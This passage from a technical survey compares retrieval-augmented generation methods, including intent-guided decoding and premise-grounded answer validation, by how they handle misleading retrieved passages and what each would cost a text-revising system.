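By the same calculation, intent-guided decoding breaks even for Qwen2.5-14B when about 10% of passages are misleading, compared with 54% for the five-step diagnosis on Gemini. The lower break-even point is much better, though the two figures come from different models and questions. The misleading sets also suit a method that relies on the model's memory, since Qwen2.5-14B could already answer 81.8% of the questions from memory. Mistral-7B could answer fewer, and reached only 42.6% with the method.

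When the method stopped a model from following the passage, the model's answer was not always correct. Across five models, the share of misleading answers fell from 57.9% to 22.5%, and the share of correct answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%. The remaining 19.2% were refusals or other answers, some of which would be new errors in a reviser.

A reviser's usual instruction would create a bigger problem, because it would make intent-guided decoding over-correct more when the evidence is bad. RARR's editor has to make the text agree with the evidence, which is close to a request for strict agreement. Under that kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted NQ-Swap answer 63.0% of the time without intent-guided decoding and 81.0% with it. The increase was what the user had asked for in that test, but anyone adapting the method for a reviser would have to change the editor's instruction first.

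### Checking support before committing

The last approach lets the model draft an answer and then checks whether the evidence supports it. In *Premise-Grounded Answer Validation and Editing for Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model extract short factual statements, or premises, from the retrieved text. The model uses these premises to draft an answer and a brief reason. A separate prompt scores how well the premises support the draft, from 0 to 1, and the model revises the answer if the score falls below a threshold.

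With GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 95.1% on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear in the passage. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", it rose from 71.2% to 73.3%.

The first gain is very large, but it starts from a suspiciously low score. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B scored 94.2% on SQuAD questions with ordinary retrieval, although the questions and scoring differed. The form of the answers may explain some of the improvement. On 100 questions, the median answer was 71 tokens long in a version that scored support without extracting premises, and 2 tokens long in the full method. On the same questions, the full method corrected 23 of the other version's 25 errors and introduced one new error.

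These tests measure how well a model uses sound evidence, and they don't include misleading passages. The method can't recognize a misleading passage because its support score depends on the question, the premises, the draft and the reason for the draft, but not on whether the premises are true. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't guarantee truth, because the evidence may be incomplete, outdated or biased.

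The check could still have prevented the MeTV edit, because the snippet doesn't support the claim that MeTV aired the show from 1988 to 1992. But the check would fail on the earlier hypothetical page that named ABC as the network in those years. It would pass a draft that named ABC and give a low score to one that named NBC, which the model would probably then revise to ABC.

A more accurate scorer would not help. If it caught every mismatch between the draft and the evidence, and the revision always removed it, the answers would be exactly as accurate as the evidence. If 90% of the drafts were correct but the evidence was right only 80% of the time, revision would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

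### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what a developer would have to provide.

| Method | Token probabilities | Model calls | Extra training | Tested on | Tried on existing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | No | One for the answer, plus one to rewrite the query for a web search | Yes, for the grader | Questions, biographies and health claims | No |
| ReliableRAG | Yes, to build the chains | Many | No | Questions that combine several facts | No |
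| Astute RAG | No | Two by default | No | Questions with short or long answers | No |
| MADAM-RAG | No | Several | No | Questions with accurate or misleading passages | No |
| Five-step diagnosis | No | The equivalent of about three | No | Questions and short claims | No, though it judged claims |
| Intent-guided decoding | Yes | Five prompts at each token | No | Questions with short answers | No |
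| Premise-grounded validation | No | Three, or four with a revision | No | Questions with short answers | Only on its own drafts |

The number of model calls could matter more for a reviser than for a system that answers one question. At three calls per claim, a text with ten claims would need about 30, in addition to the searches and edits. A reviser could avoid most of these calls by running the method only where the gate reports a contradiction. The break-even figures would then change, because they count every passage, and this smaller group probably contains a larger share of misleading ones.

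Intent-guided decoding would also be awkward to use for rewriting a whole passage. Most tokens in a good revision come straight from the original, but the memory prompts contain only a question, so they give the model no basis for predicting that wording. The method could treat ordinary copying as a conflict and make unintended changes to the text. It would be safer to settle the disputed fact as a short answer at the gate and then let the editor make any needed change.
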